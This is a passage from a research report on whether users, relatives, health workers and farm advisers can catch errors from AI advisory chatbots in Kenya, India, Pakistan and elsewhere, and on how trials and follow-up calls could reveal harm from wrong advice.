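|---|---|---|
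| What the officers did | 118 | 67 |
| Following all the advice | 480 | 115 |
| Following only the good advice | 480 | 0 |

Following all the advice would have dealt with 362 more risks and let through 48 more pieces of harmful advice. Patients would have been better off overall unless a piece of harmful advice does more than about seven and a half times as much damage as a neglected risk.

Patients might still do worse with the tool alone, because it worked from notes that an officer had written after examining and questioning them. People in the Oxford trial, who described an illness to a chatbot themselves, often left out important facts. An officer can prevent errors by supplying such facts, even without rejecting any bad advice.

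#### When officers skip the tool

*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) examines how 42 Penda staff used the first version. Some officers consulted it only for complex or unclear cases. This saves time, but an officer who wrongly thinks a case is simple will not consult it. Partly for this reason, the second version runs automatically, although the trial shows that officers can still disregard its advice.

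Officers easily caught errors about things they knew well, such as when the tool suggested medicines that were not available in Kenya or classified a local cough syrup as an antibiotic. These mistakes also made them trust its good advice less. Their ratings were a poor check on other errors. They gave a thumbs-up to 99.5% of the answers they rated, far more than the doctors' review suggests deserved it.

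The tool sometimes replaced a human check. Thirteen staff said it reduced the time they spent getting second opinions from colleagues, and one said they no longer had to go from room to room to ask. Patients gain from this if the tool is right more often than the colleague, but the colleague, unlike the tool, can come and look at the patient.

### Health workers with ChatGPT in Lagos

Workers with less training have more to gain from an assistant and may be less able to correct it. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Moosa, Malumi and colleagues, 2025) reports a Nigerian study of 12 doctors, 12 nurses and 12 community health workers. Each answered 15 real questions from women in Lagos twice, once with their usual resources and once with ChatGPT-3.5. Three doctors and a nurse rated the 1,080 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which had been written with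 ChatGPT.

The answers written with ChatGPT scored better overall, mainly because they were more complete and empathetic. For nurses and community health workers, the median scores for completeness and empathy both rose from 3 to 4. The median scores for accuracy and safety were 4 with or without ChatGPT in all three groups, although Moosa and colleagues report small improvements in the full range of scores.

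Community health workers were the least likely to say they had disagreed with ChatGPT, scoring 1.5 out of 5 on that question, compared with 2.7 for doctors. Eight members of the public then compared pairs of answers, and they most strongly preferred the ones written with ChatGPT when a community health worker had written them. They found those answers more trustworthy 70% of the time, compared with 58% for the answers doctors wrote with ChatGPT.

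That trust may have been deserved, since the answers were also more complete. The study doesn't show whether it was, because the researchers did not plant errors to see who would catch them, and ChatGPT-3.5 is long out of date. The answers written with ChatGPT were 60% longer and used harder language, so a worker reading one aloud to someone with little schooling would have to shorten it and might cut the warning.

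### Farm advisers who relay the answers

A farm adviser can check for herself, as Njeri did with her stethoscope. She can look at the field, read the label on the bottle and ask what the farmer sprayed last week. An adviser who knew fomesafen could have stopped Wu's plan if he had shown it to her before spraying.

Farm advisers in Ghana corrected Pezego-HITL's drafts, which shows that advisers can improve an assistant's answers when reviewing them is their job. But an adviser who looks something up on FarmerChat while a farmer waits may be asking because she does not know the answer, and then she is no more able than the farmer to notice a wrong dose.

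The local people who help Malawian farmers use UlangiziAI may not know enough about crops and chemicals to catch a bad answer. They could still read the question back, compare the product's name with the label and phone a farm office about any pesticide. An operator could teach these steps much faster than it could train an agronomist.

An adviser's mistakes can also spread further than a farmer's. If she repeats a wrong dose at a meeting of 30 farmers, one answer puts 30 fields at risk. But the mistake could be easier to correct, since the operator has to reach only the adviser, who knows which farmers were there.

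### When a go-between adds trust but no check

Whether a go-between reduces harm depends on how many errors she catches and how much she adds to users' trust in the advice. As an invented example, suppose that half of all farmers would act on a wrong dose from an app, but nine in ten would if an adviser repeated it. Out of 100 wrong doses, farmers would use 50 without the adviser. If she catches 30 and passes on the other 70, they will use 63. She has to catch more than 44 to reduce the number of wrong doses used, though the extra trust also leads more farmers to act on good advice. An adviser who catches too few errors can therefore be worse for cautious users than no adviser. Someone like Wu already followed the app completely, so a go-between cannot add any trust, and each error she catches reduces harm.

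Patients at Penda never saw AI Consult's screen, so they could not tell which parts of a treatment plan came from the AI and could not treat those parts with extra caution.

Frontline workers probably filter AI advice best when they form their own view first. AI Consult has this advantage because it comments on a diagnosis that the officer has already written down. A worker who starts by asking an assistant may never form a separate opinion to compare with the answer. But a separate opinion can also be wrong, and one led an ASHABot user to doubt correct advice about iron tablets.

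Incentives can also make officers less likely to stop bad advice. Penda's rankings rewarded officers for clearing red alerts, which was mostly good for patients because most alerts were sound. But one officer complained of getting a red alert for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything. An officer who rightly overrules such an alert gets a worse ranking. Penda could ask officers for a short reason when they overrule an alert, have a doctor review a sample, and leave justified refusals out of the ranking. It would then know how much good advice its officers ignore and how much bad advice they stop.

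## Can users and their families be helped to check?

Most people who use an assistant at home have no health worker or farm adviser with them, but many can ask a relative or neighbour, and a farmer can test advice in her field. A service could help users check its advice in these ways, though they will only do so if they think the assistant might be wrong.

### What users believe about AI

Many people in India assume that AI is right. For *Because AI is 100% right and safe*, Kapania, Siy and colleagues (2022) interviewed 32 people and surveyed 459, of whom 79.2% accepted decisions by AI. The paper describes four attitudes that leave users vulnerable: faith, forgiveness, self-blame and gratitude. Self-blame is especially bad for oversight, because a farmer who thinks she asked the question badly will not report a wrong dose.

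Health workers can be just as trusting. Okolo, Kamath and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 of them in rural India, and many thought AI could not make mistakes. *How Do You Explain ChatGPT to a Community Health Worker?* (Vota, 2025) describes research in which health workers watched a video of an app diagnosing pneumonia, and many assumed the app worked like a human brain. Ramjee and colleagues found that ASHABot's users were grateful for the assistant and treated it as an authority.

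Links to sources can add to this trust. CNTI, a research centre on news and technology, found in *Where Information Comes From* that interviewees in India and the United States mostly assumed a chatbot had read and understood the pages it linked to, and that its answer matched them. Education may not make users much more likely to check. The *FactShala User Study* found that most Indian internet users, in cities and villages and at every level of education, did not question where a message came from or look for a second source.

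These studies come mainly from India, so they are a weak guide to farmers in Kenya or Malawi.

#### The voice that users like best

An assistant's style affects how closely people check its answers. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025) showed 61 community health workers in Rajasthan the same health content in four styles: neutral statements, descriptions of what other health workers usually do, stories about a fellow worker, and messages in the voice of the health department.

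The workers liked the stories best, but often trusted them even when the advice was wrong. The official voice was the least popular version, but it made workers pause and cross-check. Both effects were stronger when official guidance conflicted with local conditions. A team that chose the most popular version would therefore have chosen the one that most encouraged workers to accept mistakes.

Wadhwa and colleagues suggest switching styles to suit the situation. But the official voice may have worked because health workers know the department's rules and can tell when advice departs from them. A mother who doesn't know the rules may follow the advice without questioning it.

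### One private user, in a shared household

In a trial in Lahore, Pakistan, few pregnant women used an assistant on their own. Hameed, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *Koyi Sawaal Nahi Hai* (Urdu for "There is no question"), introduced 48 women to a WhatsApp chatbot during antenatal visits in July and August 2025. The chatbot accepted text or speech and replied in both. By September, only nine women had used it, five of them more than once.

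About 71% of the women had their own smartphone, 21% shared one and 8% had none. Even when a woman had her own phone, husbands took it out with them, in-laws watched how she used it, and children interrupted her chats. There were also obstacles outside the family, as the hospital blocked phone signals in the outpatient department and the city flooded during the study.

Women often involved relatives in the decision to use the chatbot. One agreed to an interview, then said she had to consult her husband first. Many asked a mother-in-law or sister-in-law to sit with them. A 20-year-old liked the chatbot but asked whether it would cause problems in her household. The researchers assured her that her chats would stay private, but she wanted to know whether what the chatbot said would "have any effect on my household". Keeping chats private does not help a woman whose mother-in-law rejects the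 correct advice she gets.

Many women also did not ask questions, so an assistant that waits for a question would miss some of their health problems. Some said they had no questions and then described dizziness, anaemia or constant pain. A 34-year-old teacher with gestational diabetes had not sought help for her breathlessness because she thought it was "just what a mother has to endure".

Hameed and colleagues propose letting each woman decide what to share and with whom. She could send reminders about iron tablets to her husband, for example, and keep other chats to herself. The chatbot could also pass her complaint to a clinician in her own words. These are sensible ideas, but the researchers have not tested them, and two of their other suggestions seem risky:

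- If a woman writes "sometimes tired", the chatbot would tell her that tiredness is common in pregnancy and offer ways to manage her energy, without asking diagnostic questions. But tiredness can be a sign of anaemia, so the assistant should ask about other symptoms before it reassures her.
- If her questions change from food to stress or missed appointments, the chatbot would say it had noticed and offer to delete her chats. On a shared phone, that message could itself tell a relative that she had asked about something private.

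### When relatives catch errors and when they add to them

A relative can check an answer if she knows something the user doesn't. In Lahore, relatives remembered the doctor's instructions and asked questions the women had missed. One woman relied on a relative who already had children. But relatives also dismiss real problems. When a pharmacist in the study was pregnant at 19, she told her mother and mother-in-law that she was in pain. They told her the pain was ordinary, or that she was making excuses to avoid work.

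Relatives may also reject good advice. Doctors in Lahore said that when they explained how to care for a newborn's umbilical cord, some parents replied that their midwife had told them to use ghee mixed with stove soot. Suppose a relative stops the user from following 40% of wrong answers but also 20% of right ones, and the user would otherwise follow every answer. The table uses the same invented values as before, a gain of 40 from following a right answer and a loss of 400 from following a wrong one.

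| Chance that an answer is wrong | Wrong answers stopped, per 100 | Right answers stopped, per 100 | Overall effect of asking the relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8 | 19.6 | Loss of 464 |
| 5% | 2 | 19 | Gain of 40 |
| 10% | 4 | 18 | Gain of 880 |

Asking her about every answer from a fairly reliable assistant would do more harm than good. It makes more sense to ask her only about the riskiest advice, such as a new medicine or spray.

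The person whose opinion counts may not be the one who knows most. For *Accost, Accede, or Amplify*, Varanasi, Pal and Vashistha (2022) interviewed people in India about false COVID-19 messages on WhatsApp. In villages, people of higher social status strongly influenced how marginalised people interpreted the messages. Similarly, if a landowner approves a wrong dose, a labourer who has used the product for years may keep quiet.

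Sharing an answer can also lead people to trust it more than they should. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) tried out a chatbot for practising difficult conversations in *We Are Tired of Explaining*, a study of 20 community health workers in Rajasthan. Several workers wanted to play its audio to families or ask it for clinical information, although it was only a training tool. A family that hears a chatbot give the same advice as the health worker may think it has a second opinion.

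Neighbours who all ask the same assistant have the same problem, because they will probably all get the same mistake. They are more useful when they have used the product themselves. Digital Green introduces FarmerChat to some users in women's self-help groups and farmer organisations to build their confidence with the technology, according to CGAP's *Beyond the Chat*. These groups could also practise checking answers. One farmer could play an answer aloud, and the others could say what happened when they tried the same thing. But if nobody in the group knows the product, this could spread a mistake.

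Relatives in the room can make the answer worse by talking over the question or playing down the symptoms. A woman could ask her question first and consult her family once she has the answer. For private subjects, the assistant could ask whether she is free to listen before it reads anything aloud. Voice-only users need this check more than people who can read the reply silently.

### Teaching people when to doubt

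The usual remedy for trusting AI too much is to teach people about AI in general. Chigozie-Okwum, Jauhar and Jones-Garcia (2026), in *Two forms of critical AI literacy*, an article from the agricultural research network CGIAR, argue that farmers need to know different things about two kinds of assistant: existing chatbots added to farming apps, and custom chatbots that developers build from local soil data, climate patterns and indigenous knowledge.

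Farmers using an adapted chatbot presumably need to ask whether general advice suits their own soil and crops. Those using a custom one also need to ask whose knowledge went into it and whether that knowledge is still correct. Chigozie-Okwum and colleagues mainly want farmers to learn this so that they can help design the apps. That could improve the advice for everyone, including farmers who never learn to check it, but the article does not measure any effect.

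People do not always use the skills they have. Xu, Le and colleagues (2024), in *New contexts, old heuristics*, observed people aged 18 to 24 in India and the United States. Many had doubts about AI but used it anyway, accepting less accuracy to get things done quickly. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that AI literacy lessons have worked only for certain kinds of people. It also notes that making people think harder before they accept an AI's advice reduces over-reliance but can lead them to reject more good advice.

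More specific training looks better. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), researchers taught people rules for when to rely on an AI and when to ignore it, which raised the accuracy of people working with the AI by 5.2% compared with no training. A farm service could teach a similar rule aloud, which a farmer can remember without knowing how a language model works: "Use me for planting dates. Before you use a new spray, ask someone else too."

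#### Explanations and trying different inputs

Having the assistant explain its answers often backfires. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that many earlier studies found explanations made people more likely to follow wrong advice. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found no significant benefit from written or visual explanations, although showing the AI's confidence did help people judge when to follow its advice.

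Explanations can help users catch an AI's mistake if they make it obvious. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), people followed an AI's wrong answers less often when the explanation clearly showed its route through a maze crossing a wall. The part of the experiment with the clearest explanations had only 31 new participants. An explanation such as "fomesafen kills broadleaf weeds" would not have exposed the mistake in Wu's plan, but he could have recognised it from "This product is for soybean".

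Another approach lets people change the question and see whether the answer changes. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) describes systems in which health professionals change the value of a laboratory test and see how the predicted risk changes. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021), members of the public could delete words from a biography and see whether the AI's prediction changed.

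A health worker could do this by voice, asking about a baby with a fever and then asking again with the added detail that he has stopped feeding. If the advice changes from home care to hospital, she learns that feeding matters and that she should mention it next time. If the advice stays the same, she has reason to distrust the assistant, but only if she already knows that a baby who stops feeding needs urgent care.

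It is still unclear whether this would make health workers less likely to follow wrong advice. Wadhwa and colleagues measured over-reliance among them, but they did so by changing the assistant's style. Sehgal and colleagues cite a study in which Indian health workers widely misread even simple visual explanations of an AI's diagnosis. Trying several versions of a question could likewise convince someone that she understands the assistant when she doesn't.

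### Small tests within a user's reach

Some checks need no reading and no knowledge of AI. Researchers have seen people use a few of them, but there is little evidence that these checks catch an assistant's mistakes.

| Check | What it could catch | What it would miss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spray one strip and wait | Quick damage to the crop | Slow damage, or harm to the person spraying | Proposal |
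| Read the product and dose to a shopkeeper | A product for the wrong crop, or a dose far from the label | Errors the shopkeeper shares or profits from | Proposal; studies of dealers' ordinary advice |
| Ask a relative or neighbour | Errors that contradict their experience | Errors about anything new to them | Seen in Lahore, but nobody counted the errors caught |
| Ask the assistant again | Chance mishearings and unstable answers | Mistakes it repeats | Tests of models, not of users |
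| Compare several videos | Advice that other sources contradict | Mistakes the videos share | Seen among pregnant women in India |

Testing the spray on a one-mu strip would have risked less than 1% of what Wu lost. A farmer should leave an unsprayed strip beside the test strip, so that she can tell spray damage from damage by drought or pests. The assistant should tell her how many days to wait, since some products act slowly. If armyworm is spreading fast, she may lose more of her crop by waiting than the test would save.

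A shopkeeper is more useful for checking a product than for choosing one. The shopkeeper near Wu knew about fomesafen and sesame, but most of the shoppers who described a pest to Ugandan dealers got no advice. A farmer could get more help by asking a narrow question that the label answers: "Is this for maize, and how much does it say per litre?" The assistant could record that question for her to play at the counter. The dealer might still mislead her to make a sale, but anyone who can read the label could disprove the answer.

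Asking the assistant again takes only a few minutes. If it mishears the crop by chance in one call in ten, it will mishear it in both calls only about one time in a hundred. But it may repeat the mistake if the cause is the caller's accent or a local word, so getting the same answer twice proves little. The caller still has good reason to stop if the answers differ.

A second opinion also depends on how the other person responds to doubt. Sehgal and colleagues arranged phone calls in which an actor told health workers about worries over family planning. Most often the workers did not address the worry, but repeated information about health risks, contradicted the caller, promised vague help or listed medical options. A mother who questions an assistant's advice may get a similar response, without anyone checking whether she is right.

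### Does this put the burden on the wrong people?

The main objection to asking users and their families to check is that it gives extra work to the people least able to do it. Even advice like "ask your doctor" can be hard to follow, since in Lahore one consultation often took a whole day. A service can also use such advice as an excuse. Vota (2026), in *Community Health Workers Are Right to Distrust Artificial Intelligence Solutions*, argues that health workers who distrust AI understand it well, and that treating their distrust as a lack of training delays repairs to the tools. If users already tend to blame themselves, a farmer who skipped the strip test may think the dead crop is her own fault.

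This is a strong objection to relying on users' checks. Suppose an operator trains its users and assumes they now catch half of all wrong answers. The earlier rule would then let the assistant answer whenever the chance of error is below 12.5%, instead of 6.8%. If the users catch nothing, an answer at the new limit loses 15 on average, while a referral gains 10. The operator should therefore set its limits as if users caught no errors, and treat any they do catch as a bonus.

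The objection is weaker against helping users to check, because they know things that nobody else does. A farmer knows what she sprayed last week, and a mother can see that her baby has stopped feeding. The service can take on most of the effort of checking by repeating the question, telling the farmer which strip to spray, and phoning two days later to ask how the strip looks. It should never delay emergency advice for these checks.

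Researchers could find out which checks work fairly safely, without anyone spraying a field. They could play farmers recorded answers, some with a wrong dose, and ask what each farmer would do next. The most important result is how many wrong doses the farmers with the least schooling catch, and how many correct doses they reject.

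## Does the advice improve lives, and would follow-up reveal harm?

An assistant that sometimes makes mistakes may still leave most of its users better off. To show this, operators often ask users whether they like the service and whether they followed its advice, but neither answer shows whether harvests or health improved. Suppose a farmer gets a weedkiller dose that is too strong, follows it and loses part of her crop. How her case looks depends on what researchers ask or measure:

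| Evidence | What researchers find out | How her case could look |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Whether she liked and trusted the answer | A success, because it was quick and clear |
| Reported behaviour | Whether she acted on it | A success, because she sprayed |
| Measured outcome | How much she harvested | A loss, though nobody may connect it with the advice |

### What FarmerChat's users think of it

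60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025) reports on 450 phone interviews conducted in July and August 2025 with Kenyan farmers who had used FarmerChat at least once that year. The farmers were chosen at random from Digital Green's list of 7,131 users. 82% of them called the app's recommendations "very trustworthy", and 90% said they had had no problems with the app. Of the 47 who had, only eight mentioned inaccurate information.

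These farmers are a poor guide to users who cannot read. Just over half had been to a university, polytechnic or similar, and only 1% had no schooling. Text search was among the most useful features for 80% of them, and voice search for 19%. The response rate was low, at 19%, and farmers who had lost interest in the app were probably less willing to take part in a 40-minute conversation about it.

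The eight complaints came from people who noticed an error, so they don't measure how often the app was wrong. For 61% of the farmers, most or all of the app's information was new, so they had little to compare it with. Farmers who had never used a similar service reported fewer problems than those who had. Women were more likely than men to find the advice very trustworthy (90% against 79%) and less likely to report problems, although fewer of them found all of it easy to understand (58% against 66%). More women than men had heard of the app through in-person training, which may explain some of this trust but doesn't make the advice more accurate.

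The app's keenest supporters most often praised its detailed advice, quick replies and accurate weather updates. A farmer can check a forecast by waiting a day. She can also see whether pesticide advice is detailed and arrives quickly, but she can't judge from either whether the recommended dose is correct.

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) shows more directly that people can be satisfied with bad advice. In the experiment, 300 people without medical expertise rated medical answers written by doctors or by a language model. Physicians had already sorted the model's answers by accuracy. Participants rated even the less accurate ones about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and tended to say they would follow the advice, although some of it could have harmed them.

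### Did farmers do what the app recommended?

Seven in ten of the Kenyan farmers reported applying FarmerChat's advice in the previous 30 days. 60 Decibels also tried a more careful measure. Interviewers, who had each farmer's last three questions but not the app's replies, asked whether the farmer remembered a question and what he or she had done about it. Analysts later compared each account with the reply in Digital Green's records.

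Two-thirds of the farmers who remembered a question had acted on the answer. Among those whose actions the analysts could compare with the advice, 39% had done exactly what the app recommended, 41% had done part of it and 20% had done something else. One farmer in the last group bought pesticides after the app recommended a unit for rearing black soldier flies. Overall, 49% of the 450 farmers had followed a recommendation at least partly.

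This gives much better evidence than asking generally whether the advice was useful, because it links a particular answer to a particular action and sometimes to the result. One farmer had asked the app how to kill weeds in Napier grass without harming the grass. The app suggested 2,4-D, a herbicide that kills broadleaf weeds. The farmer could not remember the product's name, but reported that the weeds had died and the grass had survived.

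Following the advice does not prove that users benefited from it. If Wu, the farmer who killed his sesame, had taken part in such a survey, the analysts would have recorded a complete match between the advice and what he did.

The farmers also credited the app with large gains, and 78% said it had given them a "much better" season. Li and colleagues got similar answers in Ghana, where most of the 36 farmers they surveyed estimated that Pezego had helped them save most of their crop. Neither survey had a comparison group, so good rain or a mild year for pests could account for some of the improvement. Farmers comparing seasons from memory could also easily miss a small gain, such as the rise of about 4% in harvests in a large Indian trial of phone advice from human agronomists.

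### Trials that measured results

Randomised trials avoid the problem of good weather. They usually report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone in the middle of a group of 100 up about four places.

One of the largest trials tested PROMPTS, the Kenyan text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers. Researchers recruited 6,139 pregnant women at 40 health facilities in late 2021. At half the facilities, chosen at random, they invited the women to join PROMPTS. They then phoned women from both groups late in pregnancy and again seven to eight weeks after the birth.

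| What the researchers asked about | Gain with PROMPTS, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Knowledge, such as danger signs in pregnancy | 0.08 |
| Preparation for the birth | 0.08 |
| Routine check-ups | 0.07 |
| Care of the newborn | 0.09 |
| What health workers did at check-ups after the birth | 0.06 |
| Seeking care for danger signs | No clear effect |

The gains are small but cover many parts of care. The result for danger signs, which matters most for safety, is the least certain. The data are consistent with anything from a very slight decrease to a gain of 0.08. The women reported all the outcomes themselves, and the trial was too small to show whether fewer mothers or babies fell seriously ill.

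The trial also tested a whole service, not an AI working without supervision. PROMPTS sends prepared messages and appointment reminders, and it answers questions. Its software sorts incoming questions by subject and urgency and answers about 86% of them automatically. Trained staff answer the rest, day and night, and reply to urgent ones within a minute. Any benefit could have come from the reminders or the staff.

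#### A parenting chatbot in rural Peru

*Digital support systems to improve child development in Peru* (Fink, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 2,461 families in a mostly rural part of the Andes. The researchers randomly assigned whole communities to a parenting chatbot, home visits every two weeks or no extra help. When the children were about two and a half, field workers tested their development directly instead of relying on parents' reports.

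Children in the chatbot group scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than those with no extra help (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.19). Children who received home visits scored 0.17 higher, but the interval is wider (0.03 to 0.30), so the visits may not have been better than the chatbot. The chatbot cost about $41 per child over 18 months and the visits about $654, so the same improvement cost roughly a tenth as much with the chatbot.

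The AI in this chatbot only chose among activities that experts had written for parents, based on the child's age and development and the parents' feedback. It might suggest an unsuitable game, but it could not generate a medicine dose. The result is therefore stronger evidence for assistants that give only expert-written answers than for assistants that write their own.

Fink and colleagues also found that the chatbot did not reach some of the families who might need it most. Staff could not connect 166 of the 1,174 caregivers in the chatbot group, because the caregivers had no phone or the set-up failed. These families were poorer and less educated on average.

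The researchers expected no harm from either service and reported no unexpected events related to the trial. Ten children died during the study. Nothing suggests that the chatbot contributed to the deaths, but ten deaths across three groups are far too few to reveal a small effect on mortality.

#### Mental health and rice

The largest benefit comes from a mental-health app. In *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) tested an AI-powered app with 1,964 Mexican women who had mild to severe psychological distress. Over six months, access to the app improved their mental health by 0.3 standard deviations. The women also slept better and missed less work, and the researchers found no evidence of harm. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about advice that users cannot check, such as the right dose for a farmer to use, because the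 women could tell whether they felt less anxious.

The best evidence on spoken farm advice comes from a service without a chatbot. Ama Krushi, in the Indian state of Odisha, sends farmers recorded advice by phone and lets them record questions, which agronomists answer within a few days. Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, randomly invited half of 13,675 rice farmers to join. Harvests rose by 4.1% and yield per hectare by 1.7%. Farmers with the service were also less likely to lose more than half of their rice, and in places with too little rain this risk fell by 21%.

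Farmers can evidently benefit from good advice that they only hear. An AI assistant could improve on Ama Krushi by answering in seconds, but it could also do worse if it gives answers that no agronomist has reviewed.

### The FarmerChat and Mumbai trials

A trial of FarmerChat itself is under way in Nakuru County, Kenya. Abate et al. (2025), in *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, plan to follow 3,000 farmers in 600 villages over two growing seasons, ending in March 2027. They have assigned the villages at random to four equal groups:

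- FarmerChat, which staff help farmers install and learn to question
- a short video about a local farmer, meant to raise viewers' ambitions and encourage new ideas
- both
- neither

The main outcomes are farmers' use of advice, their knowledge and farming practices, and their control over decisions. The researchers will also measure production, income and food security. In April 2026 they added a smaller experiment within the 300 FarmerChat villages. In 100 of these, users will meet to compare experiences and give feedback to Digital Green. These meetings could reveal mistakes, but the researchers do not list errors found as an outcome.

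*AI-Supported Sexual and Reproductive Health Information and Care-Seeking among Women in India* (Jalota and Moshfegh, 2026) describes a planned three-month trial with about 4,000 women in Mumbai. One group gets no service, a second gets informational messages, a third gets the messages and a text chatbot called Myna Bolo, and a fourth gets the messages, the chatbot and a voice assistant that can phone the women. Comparing the last two groups should show whether calls help women who already have a chatbot. The researchers will also test the women's haemoglobin where they can, and may use records of referrals and online consultations, so they need not rely only on what the women remember.

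Neither trial had published results by early December 2026, although the Mumbai trial was due to end on 30 September. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* reports early observations from separate user tests of FarmerChat in India and Kenya, where farmers trusted the advice more when it matched their own experience and what other advisers told them.

#### What an average can hide

Even good results from these trials would not rule out serious harm to a few people. FarmerChat's users have asked about five questions each so far. If the roughly 1,500 farmers with the app in the Kenyan trial do the same, they will get about 7,500 answers. If one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, there is about an even chance that none of those farmers will get a dangerous answer.

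*Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* describes a second FarmerChat trial, in 317 villages (Abate et al., 2026). Researchers can expect it to detect a change in average farm revenue only if the change is about 21% or larger. If wrong advice wiped out the whole income of one farmer in a hundred, average revenue would fall by only 1%, and the trial would almost certainly miss it.

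Averages can also hide losses among a larger group. In the experiment with Kenyan business owners, the weaker performers lost money although there was no clear effect overall. The FarmerChat researchers should therefore report results separately for farmers with little schooling, and count failed crops and poisonings as well as measuring average income.

### Following up after the advice

Follow-up means finding out what happened to users after they got the advice. It can substitute for oversight because users who cannot judge an answer can often describe its results. For example, a farmer who doesn't know how the herbicide fomesafen works can see that her sesame is turning brown.

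Follow-up questions should be about things the farmer can see, such as what she sprayed, how much she used, and what the leaves look like now. An agronomist can use her answers to check the advice for her. If the service instead asks how trustworthy the advice was, she has to do the checking herself, which she cannot do. The service can compare her account with the advice it gave, as 60 Decibels did, and also with what an expert would have recommended.

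#### Calling users back

Researchers have reached very different shares of the people they wanted to follow up:

| Study | How they followed up | Share reached |
|---|---|---|
| FarmerChat survey, Kenya | Phone calls to people on a user list | 19% |
| Ama Krushi, India | Follow-up surveys | About 80% |
| Parenting chatbot, Peru | Final survey and test of the child | 89% |
| PROMPTS, Kenya | Phone calls agreed in advance, with a small phone credit | 90% |

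The PROMPTS researchers had met the women, asked their permission and promised 100 Kenyan shillings of phone credit for each survey. An operator could ask for the same permission when a user signs up. Calling every user would be expensive, but the operator could call those who got the riskiest advice. If one user in ten asks about doses, and only wrong doses cause serious harm, calling 450 of those users would find about as many cases of serious harm as calling 4,500 users at random.

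A prompt follow-up call can also help the person who asked. If an assistant has told a mother to care for her feverish baby at home, a caller can check a few hours later whether he is still feeding. If he is not, she can still take him to hospital. A voice assistant could make these calls cheaply, but it should pass any worrying reply to a person because it might repeat the original mistake.

#### Complaint lines

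A complaint line costs less because users do the calling, and it may bring in problems that nobody thought to ask about. It works well when people can see for themselves that something is wrong. Kisan e-Mitra has dealt with millions of grievances from members of India's government payment scheme for farmers, but a missing payment is easier to recognise than wrong advice.

Suppose 1,000 farmers follow advice to use a wrong dose. Half of them see damage, a fifth of those blame the advice, and a tenth of those complain, so the operator gets ten complaints. These shares are invented, but some people drop out at each step, and those who trust the assistant most or blame themselves are the least likely to complain. A low number of complaints is weak evidence of safety, but a single credible complaint about a dose is much more informative and should be enough for the operator to check who else received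 the same advice.

Voice-only users should be able to call the same number they use for advice and complain in their own language. The service should also invite them to report a bad result without having to decide whose fault it was.

#### Harvest and clinic records

Records can reveal harm that users forget or never mention. Cole and colleagues mapped every farmer's main rice plot and estimated its yield from satellite images, so they had data even for farmers who missed the surveys. They trained the yield model on 1,247 harvest samples that field staff had cut and weighed. The satellite estimates showed a gain from the service in the first year but none in the second. One difficulty was that the plot maps had gone out of date, because farmers change how much land they plant from year to year.

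Clinic records could show whether a woman the assistant referred actually arrived. They are much less useful for finding missed emergencies, because a mother who follows advice to stay at home may never appear in them. These are the assistant's most dangerous mistakes, so the operator should also call some of the people the assistant told to stay at home.

Records also seldom show what caused a bad result. Suppose 5% of farmers lose most of their crop in a normal year, and wrong advice raises this to 5.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference from harvest records alone, researchers would need about 750,000 farmers with the assistant and as many without it. If they instead called users and could recognise a loss caused by bad advice, 3,000 calls would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one. Keeping each answer and asking what the user did with it is therefore very valuable.

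### If nobody reports any harm

Even if 60 Decibels had asked its 450 farmers about serious harm and none had suffered any, the app might not be safe. As with a test that finds no dangerous answers, the true rate of harm could still be about 3/450, or 0.67%, because the chance that all 450 escape harm, (1 − *p*)^450, stays above 5% until the rate *p* reaches that level. At that rate, some 6,700 of every million users would suffer serious harm.

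| Users followed up, none harmed | The true rate could still be | Harmed people per million users |
|---|---|---|
| 450 | 0.67% | 6,700 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero. They assume that the sample is random and that users recognise and report every serious harm. If users recognised only one serious harm in five, 450 interviews with no reported serious harm would count as only 90, and the limit would rise to 3.3%, or about 33,000 people per million.

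#### Users who have stopped using the service

Follow-up can easily miss users who leave, and many leave quickly. Klapow, Zinser and colleagues studied 1,293 users of a parenting chatbot in Jamaica, Malaysia and the Philippines (*Chatbot-based health interventions in low- and middle-income countries*, 2026). Half used it for two days or less, and 93.8% completed less than a quarter of the five-week programme. Women in the Mexican trial also used the mental-health app less after the first month, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New results on AI mental health therapists* (2026).

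Most people who stop using an assistant have probably just lost interest, but some may have had a bad result. Suppose 100 of 1,000 farmers lose crops because of an assistant's advice, and 90 of those 100 stop using it. If everyone else stays, a survey of current users will find that 10 in 910 (1.1%) lost crops, when the true share is 10%. Klapow and colleagues found that messaging platforms' rules restricted follow-up once a user had stopped replying. An operator that relies on WhatsApp should therefore also ask for permission to phone users, and include former users in every survey.

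#### Harm that nobody connects with the advice

The right time to call depends on how fast the harm appears.

| Possible harm | When it appears | Would the user blame the advice? | How to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weedkiller destroys the crop | Within days | Probably | Call after two days |
| A sick baby stays at home too long | Within hours | Perhaps | Call the same day |
| Late fertiliser lowers the yield | At harvest | Rarely | Compare harvests with similar farmers' |
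| Unsafe spraying damages someone's health | Possibly after years | Almost never | Have experts read the advice |

A single follow-up call at the end of the season would come too late to help the baby, and some effects of the spray would not have shown by then. For slow harms, follow-up cannot replace experts who recognise bad advice before its effects appear.

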